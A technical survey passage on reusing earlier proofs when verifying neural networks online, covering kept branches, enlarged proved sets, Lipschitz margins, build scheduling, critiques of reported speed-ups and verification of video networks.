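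Bosman and colleagues make a similar distinction for the solvers that they restart. When the network changes, they can keep the structure of the search tree, but the old bounds and cuts may be wrong, so the solver has to compute the bounds again. When only the constants on the right-hand side of the constraints change, an old lower bound can remain useful. For example, suppose a solver minimises 2a + 3b, where a and b can't be negative and a + b = r. The minimum is at least 2r, because 2a + 3b is at least 2(a + b). This holds for every r, so the solver can update the bound for a new r without solving the problem again. But if the constraint becomes 2a + b = r, the bound no longer holds. With r = 4, the old formula gives a lower bound of 8, but a = 2 and b = 0 give a value of 4.

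In an online system, the change is usually a new input close to the old one. Bosman and colleagues expect many neurons to remain active or inactive, which would make the old search a good starting point. They still require validity checks before the solver reuses old bounds or neuron states.

The time saved by reusing verdicts depends on how often these checks succeed. Das and colleagues found this when they matched queries against stored sets. On one network for handwritten digits, 87% of the queries matched and verification ran 1.91 times as fast as without reuse. On another, only 0.5% matched, and verification slowed to 0.91 times its original speed. All the queries in a series concerned the same image with different pixels altered, so even closely related queries don't guarantee a saving.

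## How earlier results are reused when the input moves, and when that is sound

When the input set moves from X(t0) to X(t), Wei and Liu offer three ways to reuse the earlier proof. The verifier can keep its old branches and recompute only those that grew. It can verify a larger input set than it needs and then accept every later set that fits inside it. Or it can use a Lipschitz constant to calculate how far the inputs may move before an output could leave the allowed set.

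The running example, f(x) = ReLU(−2x) + ReLU(x), is simplest if the verifier cuts the input set [−5, 3] at 0 instead of −1, because the function bends at 0. Interval propagation then gives the exact output ranges, which are [0, 10] on the branch [−5, 0] and [0, 3] on the branch [0, 3]. The allowed outputs are still [−2, 12].

### Keeping the branches

A cut at 0 divides the whole number line, not just the old input set, so a verifier that stores its cuts can apply them to X(t), and the resulting branches always cover X(t). The verifier then follows the general loop without the margin test. It keeps the result for each new branch that lies inside the old branch on the same side of every cut, and recomputes the others.

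This is sound because the verifier keeps both sides of every cut, so every x in X(t) lies in some new branch. If that branch lies inside an old one, the old proof covers x. Otherwise, the verifier has just computed new bounds that cover x. In both cases, f(x) is in Y.

When the input set becomes [−6, 3], the branch [0, 3] stays the same and the other branch grows to [−6, 0]. One interval pass over the larger branch gives [0, 12], which is just inside the limits.

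The argument fails if the verifier stores the pieces instead of the cuts. Suppose the input set becomes [−6.5, 3], and the verifier only looks up its safe pieces, [−5, 0] and [0, 3]. Both are still safe, but neither contains the inputs between −6.5 and −5, so the verifier misses the violation at f(−6.5) = 13. With stored cuts, the left branch becomes [−6.5, 0] and the interval pass gives [0, 13], so the verifier can't accept that branch.

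Comparing two boxes takes only two comparisons per input, so nearly all the computation goes into recomputing the branches that grew, and there can be many of these. Suppose a controller has five inputs and its verifier has halved every input range once, which gives 32 branches. If one input drifts upwards, the 16 branches in the upper half of its range grow and the other 16 shrink. If all five drift upwards, the only branch that doesn't grow is the one in the lower half of every range, so the verifier has to recompute the other 31. Finer cuts reduce the share of branches that grow a little. With four pieces per range, 781 of the 1,024 branches grow.

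Even then the verifier saves the failed attempts. From scratch it would compute 63 boxes: the 32 final branches, and the 31 larger boxes that it had to split to get them. The same ratio holds for any number of branches, since each split replaces one box with two. So for a verifier that makes one pass per box and would choose the same cuts again, keeping the cuts saves at most about half the passes. Any larger saving has to come from branches whose verdict carries over. (Solvers that do a lot of work per branch can behave differently. When Bosman and colleagues restarted a solver from an earlier search, it finished some instances that it could not solve from scratch within the time limit.)

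### Proving a larger set than necessary

At step t0, the verifier can also prove the specification for a set X⁺ that is somewhat larger than X(t0). At each later step it only checks whether X(t) lies inside X⁺. If it does, the earlier proof guarantees that f(x) is in Y for every x in X(t), and the verifier doesn't have to run any part of the network. Cheng and Yan's chain of stored sets relies on the same kind of containment, but at an inner layer.

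Wei and Liu use linear programming to check whether one set lies inside another. Linear programming finds the largest value of a linear expression over a set defined by linear inequalities, which is called a polytope if it is bounded. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (Sadraddini and Tedrake, 2019) gives the standard test. For each inequality that defines the outer set, the test computes the largest value of the left-hand side over the inner set. The inner set lies inside the outer one if no value exceeds the right-hand side of its inequality.

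For example, suppose one of the inequalities of X⁺ is x1 + x2 ≤ 2.5, and both inputs range from 0 to 1 in the new set. The largest value of x1 + x2 over the new set is 2, so this inequality holds. The solver also returns a short proof, which adds x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 to get x1 + x2 ≤ 2. A separate program could check such a proof without trusting the solver.

If both sets are boxes, comparing their sides is enough, and no linear programming is necessary. A box over n inputs has 2n sides, as Sadraddini and Tedrake note, but 2^n corners. Comparing the sides takes 10 comparisons for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 6,144 for a small colour image. Checking the corners instead would take 32 checks for ACAS Xu and could never finish for the image.

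Making the later check this fast requires a harder proof at t0. A larger set has looser bounds and needs more branches, and the specification may be false on it. In the running example, the verifier can enlarge [−5, 3] by at most 1 on each side. If it tries 1.1, the proof fails because f(−6.1) = 12.2, even though the set it needed to verify is safe. The verifier should therefore prove X(t0) safe first and treat the larger set as optional.

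The enlargement can differ from side to side. The function rises more slowly on the right, and the specification holds up to x = 12. The largest interval that any verifier could prove is [−6, 12], where the outputs fill [0, 12]. If engineers know which way the inputs tend to move, they can put most of the enlargement on that side.

If the output limits change, the verifier must also check that its stored bounds on the outputs over X⁺ lie inside the new Y(t). Suppose the upper limit drops from 12 to 11. The bounds for [−6, 12] now fail this check, even if the input set is still [−5, 3], where the output never exceeds 10. A verifier that had also stored the bounds for [−5, 3] could still use those.

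### Calculating a margin from a Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz test starts from the slack in the old proof, which is the distance between the old output bounds and the output limits. Each limit has the form c · y ≤ b, where c · y is the sum of the outputs y, each multiplied by its coefficient in c. If the old bounds show that c · y is at most b − s on X(t0), the limit has slack s.

Now take any x in X(t), and let x′ be the nearest point of X(t0). Their distance is at most d, the distance between the two sets. If L is a Lipschitz constant, f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most L · d. It follows that

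c · f(x) = c · f(x′) + c · (f(x) − f(x′)) ≤ (b − s) + ‖c‖* · L · d.

The right-hand side is at most b if d ≤ s / (L · ‖c‖*). Each output limit gives one such bound on d, and the margin is the smallest of these bounds. If d is at most the margin, the specification holds on X(t).

The factor ‖c‖* is the dual norm of c, which is the largest value c · v can take when v has length 1 in the norm that the Lipschitz constant L uses for changes in the output. If L uses the maximum norm, which is the largest change in any single output, then ‖c‖* is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients of c. If L uses the Euclidean norm, then ‖c‖* is the Euclidean length of c.

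Using the wrong norm can make the test unsound. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a score of 3 and its only rival a score of 0, and L = 5 in the maximum norm. The rival's score minus the correct score must be at most 0, so the coefficients are 1 and −1, and the dual norm, which is the sum of their absolute values, is 2. The margin is 3 / (5 · 2) = 0.3. At that distance each score can change by up to 1.5, just enough for a tie. Using the largest absolute value, 1, instead of the sum would give a margin of 0.6. Each score could then change by up to 3, and the two classes could swap places.

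In the running example, L is 2, the slack on [−5, 3] is 2 at both output limits, and the dual norm is 1, so the margin is again exactly 1.

Cheng and Yan published this test in 2020 as Proposition 3. They let κ bound the distance from any new input to the nearest old one, and widen the old output set by L · κ in every direction. If the widened set lies inside Y, the specification holds for the new inputs. In their example, the range of each of two inputs grows from [1, 2] to [0.99, 2.01]. The farthest new point is about 0.014 from the old set, which they round up to 0.02. With L = 100, the old outputs [1, 8] widen to [−1, 10], which lies inside the allowed set [−10, 10]. The formula above gives a margin of 2/100 = 0.02, so their rounded distance is the largest that the test accepts. Wei and Liu apply the same inequality at every time step. Solving it for the distance helps there, because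 the verifier can calculate the margin once and then compare each new distance with it.

The three methods give different answers on some input sets:

| New input set | Is the specification true? | Keep the branches | Fit inside the proved set [−6, 12] | Lipschitz margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−6, 3] | yes | accepts after one pass | accepts | accepts, distance 1 |
| [−5, 5] | yes | accepts after one pass | accepts | can't decide, distance 2 |
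| [−6.5, 3] | no, f(−6.5) = 13 | finds outputs up to 13 | can't decide, −6.5 lies outside | can't decide, distance 1.5 |

The Lipschitz test fails on [−5, 5] because it applies the steepest slope everywhere, including on the right, where the slope is only 1. It also allows for outputs below 0, which this network can't produce. No sound test can accept [−6.5, 3], because the specification is false on that set. Sets like this one, with a known violation just beyond the margin, are useful for checking an implementation.

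### What the constant and the distance cost

The Lipschitz test takes almost no time at each step, provided that L and d are available. Neither is always easy to get.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) note in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* that computing the smallest valid L exactly is NP-hard. Any larger number is also sound, but shrinks the margin. The simplest choice is the product of the norms of all the layers' weight matrices. In the running example, the first layer has weights −2 and 1, with a Euclidean norm of √5, and the second has weights 1 and 1, with a norm of √2. Their product is √10, about 3.16, so the margin falls from 1 to 0.63 and the test no longer accepts [−6, 3]. In a deep network, such losses multiply across layers.

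Semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices, gives better bounds on L, but the standard method becomes very slow for deep networks. Xu and Sivaranjani divide the problem into a series of small ones, so computation time grows only in proportion to the number of layers. One variant replaces the optimisation with direct formulas and is almost instantaneous. They also calculate L for a limited region of inputs, which can make it much smaller. On very small regions, their values come close to the network's exact slope at the centre. Their constants use the Euclidean norm. If the input sets allow each of 3,072 pixels to change by d, the Euclidean distance can be as large as √3072 · d, about 55 times d, and the margin per pixel shrinks by the same factor.

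A local constant brings a further risk because it applies only to pairs of points that both lie in its region, and the test compares an old point with a new one that may lie outside. Suppose the old input set in the running example is [0, 1] and the upper limit is 3. On that set the slope is 1 and the largest output is 1, which leaves a slack of 2. A verifier that used L = 1 would calculate a margin of 2 and accept [−2, 1], even though f(−2) = 4 exceeds the limit. Cheng and Yan avoid this error by requiring the constant to hold over the whole input domain. A less demanding fix is to calculate L for an enlarged region and never let the margin reach beyond it. For [−2, 1] this gives L = 2 and a correct margin of 1.

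The distance is simple to calculate when both sets are boxes, because each input contributes separately. For other polytopes, Wei and Liu calculate it from the corners of the new set. The distance to a convex set is a convex function, so its maximum over the new set is at a corner, and in the maximum norm one linear program per corner is enough. They describe the task as linear programming, which is right if the corners are already listed. If the sets are given as inequalities, that list can be exponentially long.

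There may be no good way around this. König (2014), in *Computational Aspects of the Hausdorff Distance in Unbounded Dimension*, studied the Hausdorff distance between polytopes, which is the larger of the two one-way distances. It can be computed in polynomial time in the common norms if both polytopes are given by their corners. If they are given by inequalities, computing it is NP-hard in the Euclidean norm, even when one of them is a single point, so the one-way distance that a verifier needs is hard to compute too. König left the complexity in the maximum norm open. In practice, a verifier can put a box around the new set and measure the distance from the box to the old set. This can only overestimate the distance, so the test remains sound but accepts less often.

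### Consecutive images

For an image classifier with a local robustness specification, X(t) is the set of all images within distance ε of the current frame. Enlarging this set means proving robustness within a larger radius R of the frame at t0.

*TorchLean* (2026), a system for formal proofs about neural networks in the proof language Lean, includes the usual theorem for comparing scores. The network picks class c for every image in a ball of images if, over that ball, the lower bound on c's score is greater than the upper bound on every other score.

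Suppose the verifier has proved this for radius R around the frame x0, and a later frame xt differs from x0 by at most δ in any pixel. Any image z within ε of xt satisfies

|z − x0| ≤ |z − xt| + |xt − x0| ≤ ε + δ.

If the verifier has proved a property for every input within R of a reference frame x0, the same proof covers every input within ε of any later frame that is at most R − ε from x0. With R = 4/255 and ε = 1/255, the later frame may differ from the reference frame by up to 3/255 in every pixel.

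If R equals ε, the ball around the old frame can't contain the ball around a different new frame, except in one case that rarely matters in practice. If a pixel is brighter by δ in the new frame, brightening it by another ε gives an image that lies in the new ball but is ε + δ away from the old frame. The same argument works for a pixel that got darker. The exception arises because pixel values can't go beyond black or white, so the new ball can fit inside the old one if every pixel that changed was already within ε of an end of the scale and moved towards it. In general, a verifier that proves only the radius it needs now can't reuse the proof for the next frame by containment at the input.

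The required class also has to stay the same. If the specification is only that small disturbances don't change the network's output, this holds automatically, because xt lies in the old ball and the network assigns it to c. But the specification may take the class from another source, such as a second sensor. If that class changes from "clear road" to "pedestrian" while the frame stays within R − ε of the old ball's center, the old proof shows that the new specification is false, since the network still classifies every image in the old ball as "clear road".

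Finding a large R takes a series of related queries, like those Elsaleh and colleagues study. If the verifier has already proved a radius of 1/255, a binary search over multiples of 1/255 up to 16/255 takes four more queries. It doesn't have to find the largest R, since any proved radius above ε provides some margin. A classifier's lead and Lipschitz constant also give a radius. In the example with scores 3 and 0, the margin of 0.3 is a proved radius around a single image, although the scores may tie at exactly that distance.

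A margin of 3/255 lasts three frames if the whole picture brightens by 1/255 per frame. But a moving sharp edge changes some pixels by almost the full range of values, and no realistic R is large enough to cover that.

### Reference steps that make reuse unsound

The derivations above all measure distance from the set the verifier actually proved. A program can easily measure from a different set by mistake, and it will then look very efficient even though its reused results may be unsound.

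As with the drifting interval, measuring the change from the previous step instead of from t0 is an error. With a margin of 3/255, a pixel that brightens by 2/255 in every frame passes this check every time, even though it is 200/255 from its reference value after 100 frames.

A less obvious error arises when branches share a reference step. Suppose the verifier in the running example starts with the branches [−5, 0] and [0, 3], each with a margin of 1, and the input set changes twice:

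| Step | Input set | Left branch | Right branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−5, 3] | computed | computed |
| 1 | [−5.8, 4.5] | grew by 0.8, kept | grew by 1.5, recomputed |
| 2 | [−6.6, 4.5] | grew by another 0.8 | unchanged |

At step 1 the verifier recomputes the right branch, so the reference step for that branch becomes 1. The left branch still relies on the bounds from step 0. If the program stores a single t0 for both branches and sets it to 1, then at step 2 it will measure the left branch's distance from [−5.8, 0] instead of [−5, 0]. It will get 0.8 and accept. The true distance is 1.6, which exceeds the margin, and f(−6.6) = 13.2 violates the specification.

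Wei and Liu's Algorithm 2 has this problem if implemented literally, because it sets a single t0 inside the loop over branches. The single t0 may be only a simplification in the pseudocode, and it does not affect their proof of the Lipschitz test, which concerns one set and its own reference. Storing a reference set with each branch fixes the problem. For a box, this takes two numbers per input, or 320 numbers for 32 branches with five inputs.

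### Building the next proof in the background

A larger proved set also lets the verifier work on the next proof while the system relies on the current one. At each step, the system only has to check whether the input is in the proved set, which is quick. The slow proofs, called builds, run on other processors.

Let T be the time a build takes, and V the time its result stays valid. V is measured from the start of the build, because the verifier enlarges the input set it receives at that moment, and the inputs keep moving during the build. The result of a build that starts at time s is therefore usable from s + T until s + V. If V ≤ T, the result is out of date by the time it is ready, and extra processors don't help.

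If the next build starts at s′, its result is ready at s′ + T. To leave no gap, this must happen by s + V, so

s′ − s ≤ V − T.

Builds must start at most V − T apart. Each build occupies a process for T, so the number of processes must be at least T / (V − T), rounded up. One process is enough if V is at least 2T, but two are needed if V is 1.5T, four if V is 1.25T and ten if V is 1.1T.

For the robot that moves at no more than 2 m/s, a proof with 1 m to spare in every direction stays valid for V = 0.5 s. If a build takes T = 0.3 s, builds must start at most V − T = 0.2 s apart, which takes two processes. With a single process, the first result would expire at 0.5 s, but the second would be ready only at 0.6 s. Dividing T by V instead of V − T would wrongly give one process.

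Wei and Liu analyze this schedule in Lemma A.1. In the proof, k processes take turns, starting a build every T/k seconds. This leaves no gap if T/k ≤ V − T, which again gives k ≥ T / (V − T). But the number of processes in the lemma's statement doesn't match the spacing in the proof, so an engineer implementing the scheme should use the number derived here.

The system would remain sound despite an error in this timing, as long as it still checks at every step that X(t) lies inside a proved set. If a build is late or the inputs move faster than expected, the check fails and the system needs a fallback because it has no proof for that step. It also needs a fallback at start-up, before the first build is ready. To avoid gaps altogether, T has to be the longest possible build time, and a verifier's times can vary widely even within one benchmark, as nnenum's did on ACAS Xu. Processes that share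 a processor also slow each other down, which increases T.

The condition V > T is hard to meet for image networks. The fastest α,β-CROWN proof on the CIFAR100 benchmark took the equivalent of 24 frames at 0.1 s each. Even if no pixel changed by more than 1/255 per frame, R would have to exceed ε by more than 24/255 for the result to be useful when the proof finished, but the proofs in that benchmark are for a radius of only 1/255.

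## What the 2021 experiments measured

Wei and Liu advertise a speed-up of up to two orders of magnitude, or about 100 times. Their main test uses a network that predicts motion. It has nine inputs and four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and the verifier divides the input set into 250 branches. Each run lasts 100 time steps. Reuse made verification 94 times as fast when only the network's last layer changed, but 12 times as fast when the inputs moved. (These figures come from the 2023 revision of the paper.)

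### Moving inputs

| Method | Average time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 11.234 s | 1 |
| Keeping the branches | 2.439 s | 4.6 |
| With a further method added | 1.443 s | 7.8 |
| Fastest combination | 0.954 s | 11.8 |

The additional methods reuse a branch's earlier verdict without any new computation on that branch. Wei and Liu write that keeping branches cuts the time to about a third of the original, but the times in their table show a cut to 22%.

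Keeping the cuts alone can save only about half the passes, so a 4.6-fold gain means that the verifier also reused many verdicts. From scratch, it has to compute 499 boxes to end up with 250 branches. If every box takes the same time, it can compute about 108 boxes in 2.439 s, which suggests that it recomputed a little under half of the branches in an average step. In the fastest combination, it recomputed about 42 branches, or one in six.

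The inputs must have moved in a way fairly favorable to reuse for this to happen. Producing 250 branches takes about eight successive halvings, which can cut at most eight of the nine inputs, so a typical branch spans the full range of at least one input. If all nine inputs drifted at every step, such a branch would always extend past its old edge, and a verifier that only kept its branches would have to recompute nearly all 250.

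### What a coverage of 97% leaves open

The fastest combination also proved less of the input set safe. Wei and Liu report a coverage rate, which is an estimate from sampled inputs of how much of the input set lies in branches proved safe. It was 99.93% from scratch and 97.01% for the fastest combination, so the unproved share grew about 43-fold, from 0.07% to 2.99%. Undecided branches usually need the most splitting, so a verifier saves time by leaving more of them undecided, and this may account for some of the 12-fold speedup.

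Coverage of 97% doesn't prove the specification. In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(−2x) + ReLU(x), the input set is [−6.25, 3] and the specification allows outputs up to 12. A verifier can prove that the specification holds from −6 to 3, which is 97.3% of the input set. The specification is still false, because f(−6.25) = 12.5.

With nine inputs, a region with a small share of the volume can also span much of every input's range. A box that spans 67% of each range takes up 0.67^9, or 2.7%, of the whole set, which is small enough to fit in the unproved part. Even the 0.07% left unproved when verification starts from scratch could contain a box that spans 44% of each range.

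Coverage could still be useful as a probability, provided the samples follow the same distribution as the sensor noise. The true input would then lie in a proved branch with a chance of about 97% at each step. If the errors at different steps were independent, the chance of this holding for all 100 steps would be 0.9701^100, or about 5%. For a coverage of 99.93% it would be 93%. (An input in an unproved branch may well have a safe output, so the chance of a violation could be much smaller than these figures suggest.)

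The verifier tracks which branches it left undecided, so it doesn't need samples to determine whether it has a proof. A small branch could still be undecided even when sampled coverage is 100%.

### Changing weights

Wei and Liu propose three methods for networks whose weights change while the system runs. The simplest is again to keep the old branches. A new weight can affect every branch, so the verifier recomputes all of them and avoids repeating only the failed attempts. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) later developed this kind of search reuse for updated networks.

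The verifier can also replace each weight with an interval and prove the specification for every network whose weights lie in those intervals. The proof still holds after later updates as long as the weights stay inside the intervals. Suppose only the first weight in the running example changes, by at most r from −2. On the branch [−5, 0], the first neuron outputs at most 5(2 + r) and the second outputs 0. The result stays within the limit of 12 if r is at most 0.4.

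If the output weights, which are both 1, can also change by up to r, along with the second neuron's weight, the bound becomes 5(2 + r)(1 + r). This is 11.87 for r = 0.12 and 12.03 for r = 0.13. Allowing changes in one more layer cuts the tolerance by about two-thirds.

Later measurements suggest that such intervals may have to be narrow in practice. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) present a verification tool that can handle intervals around a network's weights. On a digit classifier with five hidden layers, they let the weights of one layer change by 0.2% of that layer's weight range, about the rounding error from storing them in 8 bits. The tool proved 69 of 100 images safe, and an older method proved 13. Learning from new data could easily change a network's weights by more than this.

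Wei and Liu's remaining method applies when only the last layer changes. For each branch, the verifier stores the bounds on the values that enter that layer. Changing the last layer's weights doesn't affect these bounds, so at each step the verifier only has to combine them with the new weights. This cut the average time from 11.402 s to 0.121 s, a factor of 94, which is the source of the advertised speedup of two orders of magnitude.

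A gain of this size is plausible given the number of multiplications in each layer. If three of the four layers are hidden, running the network once takes 900 + 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,900 multiplications before the last layer, plus 100 for each output. With three outputs, for example, the last layer would account for 1.4% of the multiplications.

The stored bounds remain valid however much the last layer changes, so this gain is little evidence of how similar consecutive problems are. Reusing the bounds also requires the input set to stay the same. A robot's inputs usually move while its network adapts, and every branch that grows then needs a new pass through all the layers.

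### An image that gets darker

Wei and Liu also tested an image that dims step by step. Reuse reduced the verification time from 64.014 s to 36.885 s, a factor of 1.7. They could not use the margin methods here because the verifier had not proved the branches safe, so there was no slack to calculate a margin from.

A gain a little below 2 is about what one would expect. If the input set is a box around the current frame, dimming shifts the range of nearly every pixel. Cutting every pixel's range would take too many branches, so nearly every branch extends past its old range and needs a new pass. The verifier then avoids repeating only the failed attempts, which are about half of all passes.

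This also means that keeping the branches can't bring image networks much closer to real time. One proof takes 36.885 s, or about 369 periods of 0.1 s. Even with no failed attempts, the verifier would have to make each pass hundreds of times faster or use far fewer branches.

### Larger networks and faster changes

The methods respond differently to the size of the network and to the rate of change:

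| Method | Deeper or wider network | Faster change |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the branches | each recomputed branch takes longer | more branches grow |
| Proving a larger input set | the first proof gets harder, but the later checks don't | the proof expires sooner |
| Lipschitz margin | the margin usually shrinks | more tests fail |
| Intervals around the weights | the bounds get looser | updates leave the intervals sooner |
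| Storing all but the last layer | the saving grows | no effect on the stored bounds |

Depth is particularly bad for the Lipschitz margin if the constant is a product over the layers. If each layer's factor is 1.5 times larger than necessary, the margin is about 5 times too small with four layers and about 58 times too small with ten.

Width has a similar effect on the weight intervals, because each neuron adds up one error per incoming value. If a neuron receives 100 values of about 1 and each weight can change by 0.001, the sum can change by 0.1. With 1,000 incoming values, it can change by 1. Tumlin and colleagues also find that disturbing wide layers, or several layers at once, makes their tool much slower.

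The last-layer method saves more work on larger networks. If the motion-prediction network had nine hidden layers of 100 neurons, the stored bounds would save 80,900 multiplications per pass instead of 20,900, and the last layer would take no longer than before. These savings hold only while the stored bounds are tight enough. If the new weights make the output bounds too loose, the verifier has to split branches and run the earlier layers again.

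### Whether the times count as real time

A verifier runs in real time if every result arrives before its deadline. In the simplest arrangement, each check has to finish before the next measurement. Henzinger and colleagues also assume this when they prove their guarantee for neural certificates. An average time can't show that every result meets its deadline, and one late result may force the system into its fallback.

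Wei and Liu label their timings only as "average computation time", which most naturally means the time per step. If so, the fastest combination for moving inputs would allow about one decision per second, and the last-layer method about eight. Neither would be fast enough for a controller with a period of 0.1 s, though the last-layer method would miss by only 0.021 s. If the timings instead covered all 100 steps, each proof from scratch would take only 0.11 s, and reuse would be much less necessary.

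The averages may or may not include the first step, which has no earlier result to reuse. If they do, the speed-up over a run of 100 steps can't exceed 100-fold, even if every later step takes no time, and the 94-fold gain is close to that limit. The first step's full proof of 11.402 s would add 0.114 s to the average, leaving only about 0.007 s for each of the other 99 steps. The last-layer method would then easily meet a period of 0.1 s after the first proof. If the averages exclude the first step, the method narrowly fails to meet that period.

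For moving inputs, excluding a first step of 11.234 s would make little difference, lowering the average from 0.954 s to 0.85 s.

A verifier that is too slow also makes its later proofs slower. Suppose measurements arrive every 0.1 s and a proof takes 0.954 s. The verifier can then use only about every tenth measurement, and the inputs may have moved ten times as far between proofs. This larger change adds more branches and uses up more margins, so the next proof takes even longer. A test that runs every step in order and lets the verifier finish each one does not measure this effect.

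Wei and Liu don't name the computer they used, and their time for verifying from scratch looks slow by 2026 standards. On the ACAS Xu networks, which are about the same size, the fastest α,β-CROWN proofs take 0.26 s. The specifications are too different for a close comparison, but a modern verifier without reuse might well beat 0.954 s on some problems.

### Checking video frame by frame

Camera input was one of Wei and Liu's main reasons for online verification, but a dimming image is much simpler than real footage. *VerifIoU* (2024) examines a more realistic case, a small network that finds the runway in pictures from an aircraft's landing approach. The method checks the pictures one at a time and calculates how far a slight change in brightness could shift the box the network draws around the runway.

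The result is a lower bound on the overlap between the predicted box and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. In one image, a brightness change of 0.002 lowered this bound to 0.34. The network was unstable when the aircraft was too far away. An online verifier would probably have little to reuse in that part of the approach, because it can get margins only from successful proofs.

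*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) verifies image networks against camera movements, again with a runway as its case study. A homography is a formula that converts one view of a flat surface into another. Defining the input set by camera movement could suit consecutive frames much better than defining it by pixel distance, because only six numbers describe the camera's position and orientation, and they change little from one frame to the next. A proof for a range of camera positions might therefore cover several later frames of the same runway.

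At least one real-time landing system does not use proofs during flight. The system in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) estimates the uncertainty of its own predictions. These estimates can be wrong in unusual conditions, which could leave the aircraft off course while the system reports high confidence, so the developers added a monitoring method adapted from satellite navigation. They describe formal verification as hard to scale to complex problems with many inputs.

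### Networks that take a whole clip

Other research verifies networks that take a whole clip as one input, for example to recognise an action. The specification is that every clip within a certain distance of a recorded one gets the same class. The proof covers all the frames together, but this is offline verification of a single large input. A clip of 30 colour frames at 32 × 32 pixels contains 92,160 numbers, compared with 3,072 for one frame.

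*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019) looks for the smallest change in optical flow, the apparent motion between adjacent frames, that could alter the network's classification of a clip. On clips from UCF101, a collection of action videos, computing the gradients took about 30 minutes per frame, and each iteration of the search then took minutes.

In 2025, *Robustness Verification of Video Classification Neural Networks* introduced VideoStar, which allows changes to the pixels themselves and is now part of NNV3. VideoStar describes a set of clips as

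x = c + α1·v1 + ... + αm·vm,

where c is the recorded clip and each v is a clip that represents one direction of change. Linear inequalities limit the coefficients α. The tool passes this set through the network layer by layer and checks whether the class can change.

Tumlin and colleagues tested the method on four-frame clips of handwritten digits. It verified 7 of 10 clips at each of three values of ε up to 3/255. Verification took 36 to 38 s per clip on average, while a four-frame clip lasts 0.4 s at ten frames per second.

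Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026), in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, reduce the work by assuming that a disturbance affects several frames in the same way, as a sticker on a road sign would. For example, a neuron in the first layer might subtract a pixel's value in one frame from its value in the next. The difference can change by up to 2ε if the two values change independently by up to ε, but it stays the same if both always change by the same amount. Varghese and colleagues calculate exact bounds for the first layer under this assumption and use faster, looser methods for the remaining layers.

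The 2021 experiments tested the method on real video, including 30-frame driving clips. With disturbances of up to 0.001 confined to patches of the image, the Lipschitz-based variant verified 84.24% of the driving clips, which is every clip that the network classified correctly. The standard method, CROWN-IBP, verified 5.61%. On action clips from UCF101, the Lipschitz-based variant verified 19.36% and CROWN-IBP verified 2.07%.

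Varghese and colleagues' speed comparison with VideoStar is less convincing. It uses 16-frame clips of traffic signs, made by repeating a still image with a small jitter. They report 0.10 to 0.17 s per clip, against 222 to 1,044 s for VideoStar. But the fast times come from a variant that estimates the output range from sample points, which they acknowledge is not strictly sound. They say that their sound variants take about as long or less, but the comparison doesn't include the share of clips that those variants verified.

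A car that ran a clip network continuously would give it overlapping clips, each with one new frame. With 16 frames per clip, 15 would be repeated from the previous clip, each one position earlier. A verifier that compared the clips position by position could find a large distance between them whenever the scene moved. To reuse earlier results, it would first have to line up the shared frames. In the first convolutional layer, it could then keep the old bounds for groups of frames that both clips contain and compute new bounds only for groups that include the new frame.

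## Comparing inputs at inner layers of the network (2021 to 2022)

Wei and Liu measure the change between images pixel by pixel, so two nearly identical frames can be far apart if a sharp edge shifts by one pixel. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues instead compare input sets at an inner layer in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2022). They found that even when two input sets barely overlap, the set that one produces at an inner layer can contain the set that the other produces. From that layer on, a proof for the larger set also covers the smaller one, as in Cheng and Yan's chain of stored sets. Cheng and Yan reuse the sets from an earlier proof, whereas Fischer and colleagues build sets meant to contain as many later ones as possible.

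### How one inner set comes to contain another

The finding concerns two ways of changing an image from MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. In a noise set, every pixel may change by up to ε. In a patch set, the pixels in a 2 × 2 block may take any values and the rest of the image stays the same.

A noise set can contain a patch set after one layer even if it contains few of the patch images at the input. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, all at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each neuron in the first layer adds or subtracts all 100 of them. Noise of up to 0.05 per pixel can shift a neuron's sum by up to 100 × 0.05 = 5. A patch that can set four pixels to any value can shift it by at most 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the patch interval lies inside the noise interval for every neuron. Yet only one in 10,000 patch images belongs to the noise set at the input, because each of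 the four pixels has to stay between 0.45 and 0.55, a tenth of its range.

Fischer and colleagues measured how often an image's noise set contains its patch sets at inner layers, using a robustly trained network with five layers of 100 neurons. They took 1,000 images whose noise sets they could verify, and two random patches for each. With ε = 0.1, the noise set contained 61.4% of the patch sets after the first layer and 82.7% after the fifth. With ε = 0.2, the figures were 62.9% and 86.6%.

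They conjecture that there are two causes. One is that over-approximations get looser from layer to layer, so they contain more. The other is that the network gradually turns pixel values into more general features, such as which digit the image shows, so similar images produce increasingly similar values. The measurements are consistent with both explanations but don't show how much each contributes. The distinction matters for verification because looser bounds make matches more likely but also make the original proof more likely to fail.

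### Building a template and matching against it

A template is a set T of values at layer k for which the verifier has already proved that the remaining layers give the correct class. Each further input set to verify is a query. The method works as follows:

1. Build a template T at layer k and prove that the layers after k map every point of T to an allowed output.
2. Propagate each new query through the first k layers, which gives an over-approximation S.
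3. If S lies inside T, report the query as proved and stop.
4. Otherwise, continue from S through the remaining layers as usual.

A match is sound for the same reason as in Cheng and Yan's chain. The first k layers map every input of the query into S, which lies inside T, and the remaining layers map every point of T to an allowed output. If nothing matches, the verifier does an ordinary proof. It also proves at least as many queries as it would without matching, as long as its bounds at each layer depend only on the bounds at the previous layer.

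This argument doesn't depend on how the template was created or how far the input has moved since. The verifier propagates every query from scratch up to layer k, so the errors with drifting inputs and shared reference steps can't occur here.

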